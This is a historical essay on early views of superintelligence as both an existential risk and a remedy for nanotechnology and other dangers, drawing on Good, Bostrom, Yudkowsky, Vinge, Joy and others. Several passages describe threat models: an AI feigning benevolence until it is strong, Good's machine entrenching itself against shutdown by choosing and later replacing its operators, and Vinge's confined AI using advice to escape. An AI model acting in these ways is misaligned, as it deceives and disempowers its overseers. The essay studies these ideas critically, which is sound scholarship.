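# Early framings of advanced AI as both a catastrophic risk and a remedy for other risks

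## Advanced AI as both danger and remedy

Between 1965 and 2013, several writers on the future of technology argued that a machine far more intelligent than people could either destroy humanity or protect it from other dangers. They thought the same power made both outcomes possible. A machine that could out-invent every human laboratory might design a defence against an engineered plague, but with the wrong goals it might kill the people who built it. Most of these writers thought somebody would eventually build such a machine, so they cared less about whether people should build one than about which one they would build first and what other technologies would exist by then.

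In the early paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described superintelligence as both a danger and a remedy. He ranked a badly programmed superintelligence fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, but he also listed superintelligence among the technologies "especially worth promoting" because it could reduce so many other threats. In his example of the danger, a superintelligence told to solve a mathematical problem kills the person who asked, as a side effect of turning all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, stated the danger more generally: people need scarce resources to survive, and a powerful machine may have other uses for those resources. They added that an unsafe machine might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to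 stop pretending. They also expected that a well-designed machine could help to eradicate diseases and avert nuclear risks.

### The main concepts

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens to wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or to permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He arrived at this category by sorting risks according to how many people they affect and how badly. It includes only harms that are both global and beyond recovery. A recession in one country is local and recoverable, while genocide is local but final for its victims. A world war fought with conventional weapons is global, but Bostrom did not count it as existential because humanity could eventually rebuild.

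The second half of the definition, about lost potential, strongly affects the later arguments. Bostrom counted a permanent halt to technological progress as an existential disaster even if everybody went on living comfortably, so giving up advanced technology forever would not avoid such a disaster. Someone who thinks a modest human future is good enough has no reason to accept this, and will look more favorably on proposals to stop dangerous research.

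Bostrom's earlier paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far surpasses even the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. A chess computer that beats every grandmaster does not qualify. A superintelligence would also be better than people at persuading, negotiating and planning, which is why these writers doubted that its makers could outwit it. The definition applies however the system is built, so it covers both a program written from scratch and an "upload", a human mind copied from a brain into a computer and then improved.

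The usual account of how superintelligence would arrive is the intelligence explosion, a phrase that the mathematician I. J. Good popularized in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people do. Those machines would design still better ones, and the process would repeat until human intelligence was far behind. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) described the result as a chain of events that leads "fairly rapidly" from human-level AI to systems far more capable than humanity as a whole.

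The argument for an intelligence explosion does not settle how fast it would happen. Yudkowsky, Salamon and their colleagues described two opposing effects. Each improvement makes the machine a better researcher, which speeds up the next improvement. But researchers of any kind find the easy improvements first, so each further step may take more work than the last. They judged that the first effect would probably be stronger, partly because they thought software was the bottleneck. By the time somebody wrote the right program, there might be a glut of cheap hardware on which to run many fast copies of it. They based this judgement on several suggestive factors and conceded that the rate was hard to estimate. If they were right, the change could happen too fast for the people responsible for safety rules to keep up, whereas a slow explosion, or none, would leave time to correct mistakes.

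Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, called the hoped-for remedy "Friendly AI." In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he used "Friendly" to mean benevolent, with the capital letter marking a technical sense. The 2010 paper defines a Friendly AI in full as one whose motives are benevolent and reliably remain so while it improves itself. This definition excludes a machine that starts with good goals but loses them as it revises itself, as well as one that has bad goals but is restrained by rules.

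The 2010 paper illustrates the demand for stability with the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, because he does not now want people to die. Similarly, a machine that wanted to be benevolent, and could foresee the effects of rewriting itself, would have a reason to keep its benevolence. The designers must then find, among the minds they might build, one that prefers to be Friendly from the start. They might guarantee what such a machine would try to do, though not what it would achieve, much as an engineer inspecting the chess computer Deep Blue could confirm that it searches for winning positions without knowing whether it will beat Kasparov.

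Defining "benevolent" is harder. Human values are complicated, and people cannot list them by looking inward. Values also change. The 2010 paper observes that an AI that held firmly to the explicit moral values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. It suggests that the machine might learn values by studying people, or do what people would ask of it if they knew more and could think faster. The paper presents these as research directions, and nobody had a working design.

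### Why nanotechnology was the companion danger

Around 2000, molecular nanotechnology was the standard example of a threat that AI was meant to save people from. The term referred to proposed machines, far too small to see, that would build things atom by atom and could copy themselves. The engineer K. Eric Drexler made the idea famous. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he recalled introducing the word "nanotechnology" in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* to describe the physicist Richard Feynman's vision of tiny machines making atomically precise products. Most of these discussions centered on the assembler, a device that would take a design, feedstock chemicals and energy and produce a wide range of solid objects with every atom in its intended place.

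Drexler saw that the danger lay in copying. If each machine copies itself once per cycle and material doesn't run out, one machine becomes more than a thousand after ten cycles and more than a million after twenty. In a passage on the website of the Foresight Institute, which he co-founded, Drexler imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that outcompete the real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". People in the field called this the grey goo problem. Drexler explained that the replicators need not be grey or gooey, and that the name was meant to convey that something can outcompete other organisms and still be less valuable than crabgrass.

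Bostrom worried less about grey goo, which in the strict sense is an accident, than about the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology. He ranked misuse first among the risks of sudden extinction and the accident sixth. He argued that careful engineers could avoid self-replication altogether, make their machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in the wild, or design them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. These precautions would not stop someone who wants to do harm.

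Three features set nanotechnology apart from the other hazards on Bostrom's list. First, replicators could copy themselves, so a single release might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Second, their materials would be cheap. Nuclear weapons require rare isotopes and large plants that inspectors can identify, but replicators would need neither, so governments would have little to watch. Third, Bostrom expected attack to be easier than defence, because designing a destructive replicator seemed considerably simpler than building what he called a global nanotech immune system, a network of defences able to find and destroy hostile replicators everywhere. He therefore foresaw a period of vulnerability between the first dangerous replicators and the first adequate shield. Even states that had defences against a small attack might start an arms race in which each side had strong reasons to strike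 first.

Bostrom ranked all-out nuclear war second of eleven risks. He was unsure that it would kill everybody, but he noted that civilisation might collapse and fail to recover. He did not consider a smaller exchange, such as one between India and Pakistan, an existential risk. An engineered virus, which can also copy itself, came fifth. Runaway global warming came last, and he hoped that people would have the technology to counteract it before it became truly dangerous. These rankings were one philosopher's rough estimates, offered as a basis for discussion, and he had no data for the top entry because nobody had built an assembler.

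The choice of nanotechnology as the example shaped the argument for AI as a remedy. A superintelligence seemed promising because, if defences are harder to invent than weapons, a much better inventor could shorten the dangerous period before defences exist. It is less clear how greater inventive ability would reduce a danger that persists because governments distrust one another, although Bostrom thought a superintelligence could also advise on policy.

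### The people and organisations

A small group developed these ideas, communicating largely by email. Its two most important mailing lists were Extropians and SL4. The Extropians list, active from the early 1990s, brought together transhumanists, who hoped to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. Yudkowsky started SL4 around 2000 for ideas that most futurists of the time found too extreme. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of a scale he had devised to rank how startling a technology seems.

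In 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute to build Friendly AI. "The Singularity" was by then a popular name for the intelligence explosion and its aftermath. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled that he had once been convinced that if humanity survived long enough to reach the Singularity, the resulting intelligence would be too smart to go wrong. Even after he became concerned with Friendly AI, he wrote, he did not at first feel that failure was really possible. By 2010 the institute described its work as research, education and conferences. It ran an annual Singularity Summit and a visiting fellows programme, and admitted that it was too small to do all the research it thought necessary. In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

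Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, brought the subject into academic journals. The acknowledgements in his 2002 paper suggest how closely the participants knew one another. He thanked Brian Atkins, the economist Robin Hanson, the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas and Bill Joy, the best-known advocate of giving up the technologies in question. He had presented an earlier version of the paper at a Foresight Institute gathering in Palo Alto in April 2001.

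Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković later edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). Yudkowsky's chapter in it, *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), is the fullest statement of the two-sided view. In a draft finished two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2006) remarked that he had found no major existing works on the catastrophic risks of AI to cite.

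### Four positions and three disputes

Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed in 2000 that people give up the most dangerous lines of research, including AI and nanotechnology, an approach later writers call relinquishment. Bostrom thought a complete ban would fail. He recommended influencing the order in which technologies arrive, with superintelligence early because it could help with other risks. Yudkowsky also preferred AI to arrive before nanotechnology, but only if the AI was Friendly, and he wanted researchers to work directly on making it so. The remaining proposal was a single authority at the top of the world order that could prevent anyone from releasing a replicator or starting an arms race. Bostrom called this a singleton and noted that a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence could fill the role.

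These positions overlap. A Friendly AI powerful enough to stop every nanotechnological attack would in effect be a guardian, and Bostrom accepted temporary restrictions on assemblers, enforced by military action if necessary. Supporters of the positions disagree on three matters.

They disagree about order and timing. The case for developing AI before nanotechnology assumes that superintelligence would help with nanotechnology more than nanotechnology would help with superintelligence, and that AI can arrive in time. Bostrom said he would have liked to know how likely superintelligence was to come before advanced nanotechnology. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* he had made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, but the institute's 2010 paper did not place much confidence in human-level AI within a few decades.

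Another disagreement is over whether anyone could stop AI from being developed. Bostrom held that it is probably impossible to stop a feasible technology with large commercial value from being developed, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought a restrictive treaty would be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the advantage it would give to whoever had it. If they were wrong, and people could refuse to build any such machine, there is much less reason to choose which one to build first.

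The last dispute is about how the argument affected the people who heard it. Anyone persuaded that the first superintelligence will settle humanity's fate, and that a good one would remove most other dangers, has a motive to build it before somebody less careful does. The 2010 paper warned of an AI "arms race" that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win. It expressed hope that research and international cooperation would prevent such a race, while its authors' institute continued to promote the development of Friendly AI.

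## Earlier hopes that machines would save humanity, 1965 to 2000

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Good opened his 1965 paper by claiming that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". He was a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes in the Second World War. His ultraintelligent machine is close to what Bostrom later called a superintelligence. He based the paper on talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to his note reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

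Most of the paper concerns memory, meaning and how groups of brain cells might store ideas, because Good thought designers would have to understand human thought better before building the machine. He gave about four pages to the machine's value, arguing partly in economic terms. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would be worth far more, perhaps a million times as much, since it would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely. He was unsure, however, whether its value would be positive or negative, because the machine might instead make people redundant.

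Good did not say in those pages what people needed saving from. He came closest when he remarked that the machines would create social problems but might also solve them, along with the problems "created by microbes and men". The usual list of threats comes from a later writer, Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who interviewed Good's friends. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat wrote that Good was thinking of the nuclear arms race, pollution and war. Barrat suspected that Good had watched early computers help to defeat one mortal enemy and hoped that better ones could do it again. This is a reasonable guess about Good's motives, but Good's own argument was the more general one that a much better problem-solver would solve more problems, including any that might prove fatal. That is a reason to want the machine, but it does not explain why people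 would die out without it or why it had to come early.

Good had described the benefits more fully three years before. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He expected a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby to cost many times more, and one with that of the baby Newton to cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Science would then advance explosively, with medicine making "giant strides every month". Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In the 1965 paper he was less exact, and thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth,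 *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*).

In the 1962 chapter, Good also expected the machines to give political and economic advice, provided that they were properly "motivated". He wrote that they would need to give this advice because they would cause problems themselves. They would bring overpopulation by eliminating disease, and the efficient robots they designed would put people out of work. An editor of the book added a caution that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. This is a fair objection to Good's general argument, since the threat that matters most could be one of the hard problems.

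Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He was optimistic that this would happen. If America and Russia built the first two, he thought, the machines would meet at a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and presumably decide to merge. He called this a possible route to world government.

In the 1965 paper, the rescue depended on a condition. Good's best-known sentence calls the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat noted that writers often leave out this condition. Good offered no method of control and expected to learn one from the machine. This would work only if the machine were already willing to answer honestly, and securing that willingness is most of what a method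 of control would have to achieve. He also did not explain what would keep the machine docile once it had designed its successors.

Late in life Good reversed the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. In 1998 the IEEE Computer Society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. Writing in the third person, he said that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction,'" according to Barrat, who got a copy from Good's assistant Leslie Pendleton. Good did not read the biography aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat thought that probably only Pendleton knew it existed, so the evidence for the reversal is a few lines in one document. Good had come to believe that international competition would prevent people from stopping a takeover by the machines, and he compared people to lemmings. In 1962 he had expected the rivals' machines to settle their differences at a conference. He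 seems to have still believed in the intelligence explosion after losing confidence in the politics around it.

### Machines as defenders

The danger Drexler had in mind was the runaway replicator. In *Engines of Creation* he also proposed a defence called an active shield, an automated system of tiny machines spread through the environment that would hunt down dangerous replicators much as white blood cells hunt down germs. He did not think people could rely on passive barriers, because a replicator can be small and tough enough to get past them and needs to do so only once.

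Active shields face the imbalance between attack and defence that Bostrom later described. They would have to recognise replicators nobody has yet seen, spare ordinary living things and avoid getting out of control themselves. Drexler proposed letting machines do much of the engineering. He expected computers built by assemblers to run perhaps a million times faster than a human brain, so an automated engineer could use them to finish a very long design project quickly. Until the shields were ready, he wanted the leading developers to keep their lead and confine assemblers to sealed laboratories or to versions that could not copy themselves freely.

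Drexler relied on a narrower kind of AI than Good did. He distinguished technical AI, which handles physical design, from social AI, which understands and deals with people, and designing shields would mainly require the first. A machine that is brilliant at molecular engineering but poor at persuasion would not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, and its owners might find it easier to control. But it could also design weapons, so Drexler's plan depends on who has the automated engineers first and what they ask them to design. His plan also makes AI depend partly on nanotechnology, since assemblers would build the fast computers. Bostrom and Yudkowsky later hoped that AI could arrive before nanotechnology.

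*AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) reprints a 1988 passage in which the roboticist Hans Moravec admitted that intelligent machines "threaten our existence", since even machines no cleverer than people would have enormous advantages in competition with them. He still thought there was little choice but to rush ahead. Sooner or later, he argued, a deadly virus will evolve, an asteroid will strike or the sun will expand, and a larger and more competent culture has a better chance of foreseeing and dealing with such dangers. If it grows fast enough, it might survive forever.

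To his credit, Moravec names the threats and admits the downside. But most of these threats are slow or rare. Large asteroids strike millions of years apart, and the sun will not expand for billions of years, so his own examples leave time to spend a century or two making the machines safe. And Moravec hoped to preserve "our culture", which machines might carry on after people had gone, but readers who want human beings to survive may not count that as a rescue.

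### Vinge on whether anyone could prevent it

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge doubted that people would have much influence over the outcome. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and wrote that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

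Vinge saw four ways superhuman intelligence could arise. Engineers might build a computer that was awake and more intelligent than any person. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users. People might become so closely connected to their computers that the combination could reasonably be called superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain itself. The first three depended largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his date mainly on its steady improvement over the previous decades.

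Closing one of these many routes would leave the others open. Vinge allowed that the whole thing might prove impossible, for example if minds needed far more computing power than expected. But if it could happen, he thought it would. Even governments that understood the threat and were terrified of it would keep going, because each advance in automation brings economic and military advantages that are hard to refuse. If one country banned the work, it would only ensure that someone else succeeded first.

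An author named Cade had made a similar case in 1966, in a passage that lukeprog also reprints. Cade reasoned that a nation would spend a fortune on such a machine only if it meant to use it fully, by letting it decide national policy. Withholding information from the machine would lead to poor advice, but giving it everything would in effect let it govern. A nation governed this way would soon dominate the others, who would have to follow its example or submit. Cade expected the process to end in a single authority over the Earth, which he called a dictatorship, whereas Good's similar route to world government ended well.

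Vinge and Cade both assumed, without proving it, that governments cannot agree to hold back together, or cannot check that the others are complying. Their reasoning shows why one country acting alone would gain little from a ban, which is a weaker conclusion than Vinge's.

Vinge offered less hope of rescue than Good did. He quoted Good's account of the intelligence explosion and objected that the machine Good described would not be humanity's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He listed physical extinction among the possible results. He suggested putting more effort into intelligence amplification, which means making people smarter, often by connecting them more closely to computers. He thought this would be easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems when it produced human beings, but he did not think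 it was entirely safe, because people have inherited a long history of deadly competition.

### Yudkowsky's race against nanotechnology

In *Major Technologies*, a January 1999 message to the Extropians mailing list, the nineteen-year-old Yudkowsky predicted "a major storm" within fifteen years unless somebody achieved a "quick kill" in AI. In a passage that another subscriber, Billy Brown, quoted back to him, he called such a quick kill humanity's primary hope of survival and said that he intended to oversee an open-source project to achieve it. Brown questioned how bad some of the alternatives were. He wrote that a nuclear war fought with the arsenals of the time would kill huge numbers of people but would set industry back only to its level before the Second World War, for a couple of decades, and that superhuman intelligence would still come eventually.

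Brown's objection is good, and it helps explain why nanotechnology mattered so much to Yudkowsky. A survivable nuclear war would only delay the Singularity, so it gives no reason to hurry, but replicators that killed everybody would prevent it permanently.

Soon afterwards, Yudkowsky estimated dates for the race in the thread *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)*. He gave humanity no more than a 30% chance of surviving, and probably less. His most realistic date for "seed AI transcendence", when a self-improving AI surpasses human intelligence, was 2020. He expected "nanowar", a war fought with molecular nanotechnology, before 2015. In the most optimistic case, his own project, Elisson, would succeed in 2006, while the earliest nanowar might come in 2003.

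On the realistic dates, AI arrives at least five years too late. Even the optimistic date for AI falls three years after the earliest date for nanowar. People would survive only if AI came unusually soon or nanotechnology unusually late, and Yudkowsky thought he could affect only the timing of AI. He said he did not care for its own sake whether the Singularity came now or in ten thousand years. He was in a hurry because each year of waiting gave humanity another chance to destroy itself, and for that reason, he wrote, he was "not being picky about what kind of Singularity I'll accept".

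In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)* (August 1999), Yudkowsky also defended choosing AI over Vinge's other routes, arguing with a subscriber who preferred to improve human minds. Citing a study by the nanotechnology researcher Ralph Merkle, he estimated that copying one person's brain into a computer would take until 2040, even with an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. But he expected almost everything Drexler had written about to exist within a year of the first assembler. If that was right, people would have no time to design active shields after assemblers arrived, so the designer would have to exist beforehand.

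*The Plan to Singularity* (1999) turned the argument into a programme of work. Yudkowsky said that AI was the best candidate for creating the Singularity and that nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. "To win, we need to create an AI," he wrote. "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." He set a target of 2010, preferably 2005, and explained that these were deadlines for beating more destructive technologies, not the dates he thought most likely. He accepted that both fields might move more slowly, but said nobody could count on having until 2020.

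Under the plan, volunteers would write a shared AI architecture and give it away, as programmers had done with the Linux operating system. Businesses would first use it for simple tasks such as finding errors in software, and the money they saved would pay for an industry of people improving it. Eventually the system would be good enough to redesign itself, starting below human intelligence and then surpassing it. A nonprofit institute would pay for the first prototype and the last stage.

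Yudkowsky advised supporters to be ready to oppose rules on AI development, or to evade them if governments passed them, and he mentioned moving the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. This was consistent with his predicted dates, since any law that delayed AI by five years would allow five more years of work on nanotechnology before AI arrived. This stance also left the plan little room for the slow, supervised development that someone worried about the AI would want.

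After Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, he marked much of the document as obsolete. He now planned for a private team to build the AI, and thought an industry might not be necessary. The predicted dates hardly changed. In an introduction to the Singularity on its website in October 2000, the institute wrote that its AI would pass human intelligence between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The institute, which was seeking donations, called this only a guess and said that much depended on funding. All these dates passed without a nanowar or a self-improving AI of the kind the institute had planned.

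### The machine itself as a danger

Nearly all of these writers said somewhere that intelligent machines could be dangerous. Drexler, for example, named thinking machines alongside replicators as a basic threat to life on Earth. But these writers said much less about how a machine built to help people would come to harm them, or how its designers could prevent it.

Good came closest to describing both the promise and the danger. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that an intelligence explosion might lead to "a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. In a 1970 passage that lukeprog reprints, he explained why nobody should count on switching the machine off. The machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid and choose older men who would not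 worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its critics ridiculed and finally imprisoned. Since each step might look like sensible advice, Good concluded that people would have to watch the machine's motivation, as they do with politicians. He proposed an association to study the subject and hoped for a thorough discussion of safeguards by 1980.

He did not say how to give a machine the right motivation. In 1982 he observed that philosophers had failed to settle what ethics is in 2,500 years, and suggested that people might be able to build the ultraintelligent machine first and ask it. They would then have to rely on the machine to behave well before it had answered, just as they would have had to rely on the machine of 1965 to be docile.

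Vinge attributed to Drexler the idea that people could keep a superhuman machine isolated, examine its results and use them safely. In reply, he asked readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. One minute of the masters' time would last almost two years for the prisoner, long enough to compose "helpful advice" that leads to an escape. Vinge also considered building rules into the machine, but thought that any rules strict enough to work would make it less capable than a machine without them, so competition would favour the more dangerous kind. His account gives real reasons why control might fail, but it assumes a captive that already wants to get out. He did not explain how a machine would come to want that, or whether a designer could make one that did not.

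The gap is widest in Yudkowsky's early writings. Brown had asked Yudkowsky to make sure that the AI would still have a decent chance of being sane if a truck hit him halfway through the project. In *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky answered that sanity was mostly a matter of "not doing stupid things" and that he had already written down most of the major precautions in his technical notes on building such an AI. He added that he would not ask for more time, because "Zyvex won't wait". Zyvex, a Texas company founded two years earlier, was trying to build an assembler. Yudkowsky recognised that an AI could go wrong, but he treated this as a risk that a competent programmer would avoid without special effort.

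In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky defined failure as an event that sterilises the Earth and destroys all intelligent life in the solar system. A nanowar could do this, but an AI that killed every human being and carried on would not, because the AI would itself be intelligent life. He wrote that billions of deaths would probably count as "at least a partial failure", and that most supporters wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible. But he defined success as the existence of at least one mind of more than human intelligence with enough power to prevent catastrophe, and did not require this mind to care about people. He still believed then that such a mind would be too smart to go wrong. In October 2000 the institute answered "Yes" to the question of whether such minds would be friendly to humanity, at least for its own design, and added that otherwise it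 would not exist.

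## The case for giving up dangerous technologies

In March 2000, while Yudkowsky was planning to build AI before nanotechnology arrived, Bill Joy proposed that people build neither. Joy was the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems. He had developed an early version of the Unix operating system as a graduate student and had co-chaired a presidential commission on information technology, so readers could not easily dismiss him as someone who disliked computers. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in the April issue of Wired magazine, covered genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Markoff (2000) reported that Joy included superintelligent machines under robotics and feared they might compete with their creators for resources.

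### Why Joy feared these technologies more than nuclear weapons

Joy had given a short version of the argument in an October 1999 talk, which the American Academy of Arts and Sciences printed as *Technology and Humanity Reach A Crossroads* (2000). He said that twentieth-century weapons often required large operations such as uranium processing, or expertise and facilities that few people had. In the Wired essay he wrote that the new technologies would need neither large facilities nor rare raw materials, and that "Knowledge alone will enable the use of them." He expected ordinary computers to become about a million times more powerful by 2029. In Salon's *Killjoy* (2000) he predicted that within twenty or thirty years a disturbed person could design a new disease on such a computer and then make it.

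Joy also thought that replication made the new technologies different in kind. In Walker's *An Interview with Bill Joy*, he contrasted a bomb, which somebody has to build and set off, with influenza, which takes over part of the body to copy itself and then passes to the next person. An engineered organism or machine that copied itself would keep spreading until it reached some limit, and nobody could call it back. Joy pointed out that it would spread the same way if somebody released it by accident.

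Together, accessible knowledge and replication greatly increase the number of people who could cause a catastrophe. In the nuclear age, Joy told Salon, only the American and Soviet governments had arsenals large enough to destroy civilisations. He thought society might just manage to supervise many companies with dangerous laboratories, but not every person. Simple arithmetic supports him, because deterring almost everybody is not enough when so many people have the means. If a million people could start a deadly epidemic, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would do it that year would be about 63%.

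Joy listed several other differences that would make regulation harder. Progress was very fast, and its results were hard to foresee. Companies were developing the technologies for profit, whereas armies had controlled many of the earlier ones. The new technologies also blurred the line between machines and living things.

Joy did not think better defences would solve the problem. Like Drexler and Bostrom, he believed attackers had the advantage, since a defender would have to stop every engineered virus, including ones nobody had seen before. Drexler and Bostrom looked to machines for help, but Joy told Salon that many of these problems had no technical fix and would need ethical and political solutions.

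His argument is strongest for genetic engineering, because natural diseases already show what a self-copying agent can do. In Huang's *How much do we need to know?* (2006), he also cited a real case of dangerous knowledge, a recent article in the journal *Science* about the 1918 influenza virus. The virus was too dangerous to send by courier, but a laboratory could reconstruct it, and anyone could download the gene sequences of pathogens. His argument about nanotechnology and superintelligent robots relied on extrapolation, because nobody had built such machines.

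### Limiting the pursuit of knowledge

Joy called his remedy relinquishment. Markoff quotes him as wanting to limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". This goes further than banning weapons. If knowledge is the only scarce ingredient in a weapon, a ban on building it comes too late, because too many people already know how.

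He was vague about which knowledge he meant. He told Salon that society would have to restrict people's actions, the information or the tools. One suggestion was a kind of secret patent that would let a company profit from research on a virus without publishing the details. He immediately doubted that anybody could enforce a patent whose contents were secret, and said the idea sounded like Kafka.

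He also gave different accounts of whom he feared. In the Salon interview he said he was not worried about commercial companies, only about "crazy people" getting hold of their tools. He told Walker that he worried less about a megalomaniac than about a normal business venture causing a disaster nobody had foreseen. The two dangers call for different remedies. Secrecy might keep a pathogen's design from a murderer, but it would not prevent a mistake by the company that owns the design. Somebody would have to supervise or stop the company's research.

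Joy cited the American government's decision to abandon biological weapons as a precedent and also drew on the international bans on biological and chemical weapons. These examples show that governments have sometimes given up a whole class of weapons they knew how to make. He accepted that any such agreement would need verification, so that each party could check that the others were keeping it. For genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he wrote, verification would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. This makes sense if dangerous work can happen in any small laboratory, since the people working there may be the only ones who know about it, but a code of ethics depends on the honesty of the people it is supposed to check.

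Joy was not confident that governments or companies would adopt his plan. He told Markoff he doubted that anybody could rein in these advances in the commercial world, and he told Salon that any action was a very long way off.

### The replies of Kurzweil and More

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer known for his optimism about technology, had helped draw Joy's attention to these dangers. In *Promise + Peril* (2000), Kurzweil wrote that he often ended up defending Joy against critics who thought the technologies were impossible. He also accepted some relinquishment, but disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. He proposed "fine-grained" relinquishment, which would rule out specific dangerous designs and leave the rest of the field open.

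Kurzweil thought nobody could separate nanotechnology from the rest of industry, because it came from a trend toward smaller parts in every kind of technology and many unrelated projects were working on it. Giving up broad fields would also abandon people with cancer and other diseases that the research might cure, and it would be "economic suicide" for any country that did so alone. His main argument about safety was that a broad ban would drive the work underground. Terrorists and other irresponsible people would continue it without ethics or regulation, and only they would have the expertise.

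These arguments are hard to reconcile. If nanotechnology depends on progress across all of industry, a hidden group cut off from that industry should find it very hard to develop, so a ban would slow the terrorists too. Kurzweil's warning is more convincing for a nearly finished technology, which a small group could complete with tools already on the market. He thought genetically engineered pathogens were at this stage, but that self-replicating nanotechnology was at least one decade away and probably more than two.

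Kurzweil offered computer viruses as evidence that defences can keep up with threats. People had once feared that these self-copying programs would destroy computer networks, but programmers developed protective software, and Kurzweil put the damage at much less than 0.1% of the benefit from computers. He admitted that biological viruses are deadlier, but argued that people would therefore defend themselves far more seriously. The comparison leaves out Joy's point about irreversibility. Computer users can tolerate occasional failures because they can repair the damage and restore their files, but a defence against a lethal plague that failed just as rarely might still allow a catastrophe that no one could undo.

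Max More, a philosopher who led a transhumanist organisation, was much harsher. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he called relinquishment unworkable and "ethically appalling". He argued that it would need the agreement of six billion people, many of whom badly needed the medical and material benefits of the technologies. He noted that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although these are terrifying and comparatively easy to detect.

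More compared Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the best bet because it requires little sacrifice and might avert an infinite loss. Giving up technology would be a similarly good bet if it required little sacrifice and greatly reduced the chance of extinction. More denied both conditions. He put the chance of a successful worldwide ban at practically zero and thought a partial ban would make disaster more likely, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the technology to those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition". He also argued that a ban would sacrifice lives, since people would keep dying of diseases and old age that the research might have cured.

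Part of the disagreement was about values. More wrote that he found mere survival inadequate, and that relinquishment might be wrong even if it improved humanity's odds of survival. Readers who care most about survival can set this argument aside, but they would still need to answer his claim about partial bans.

Other critics questioned whether Joy could choose which technologies to give up. The Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* reports the computer scientist Michael Dertouzos's observation that even with decades of hindsight, people cannot agree whether cars have been good or bad for society. He thought it unrealistic to judge inventions that did not exist yet. Glenn Reynolds, a member of the institute's board, accepted that dangerous uses of nanotechnology might have an early advantage, but suggested that the world might have too little technology rather than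 too much.

### The Foresight guidelines as a middle way

Kurzweil's main example of fine-grained relinquishment was the Foresight Institute's guidelines for nanotechnology, which Drexler, Ralph Merkle and ten others had drafted at a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. Joy joined a discussion of them in May 2000 and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. The institute released the first public version of the guidelines the following month.

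The central rule is that artificial replicators must not be able to copy themselves in a natural, uncontrolled environment. One safeguard is to make the machines depend on an artificial chemical, as Bostrom also recommended. Another is Merkle's "broadcast architecture", in which machines lack complete instructions for copying themselves and must receive them from a central source, so the copying stops if the operators stop transmitting. If a machine does carry its own instructions, the designers should encrypt them so that any copying error scrambles the whole blueprint. This would keep the machines from evolving by preventing small mutations from accumulating.

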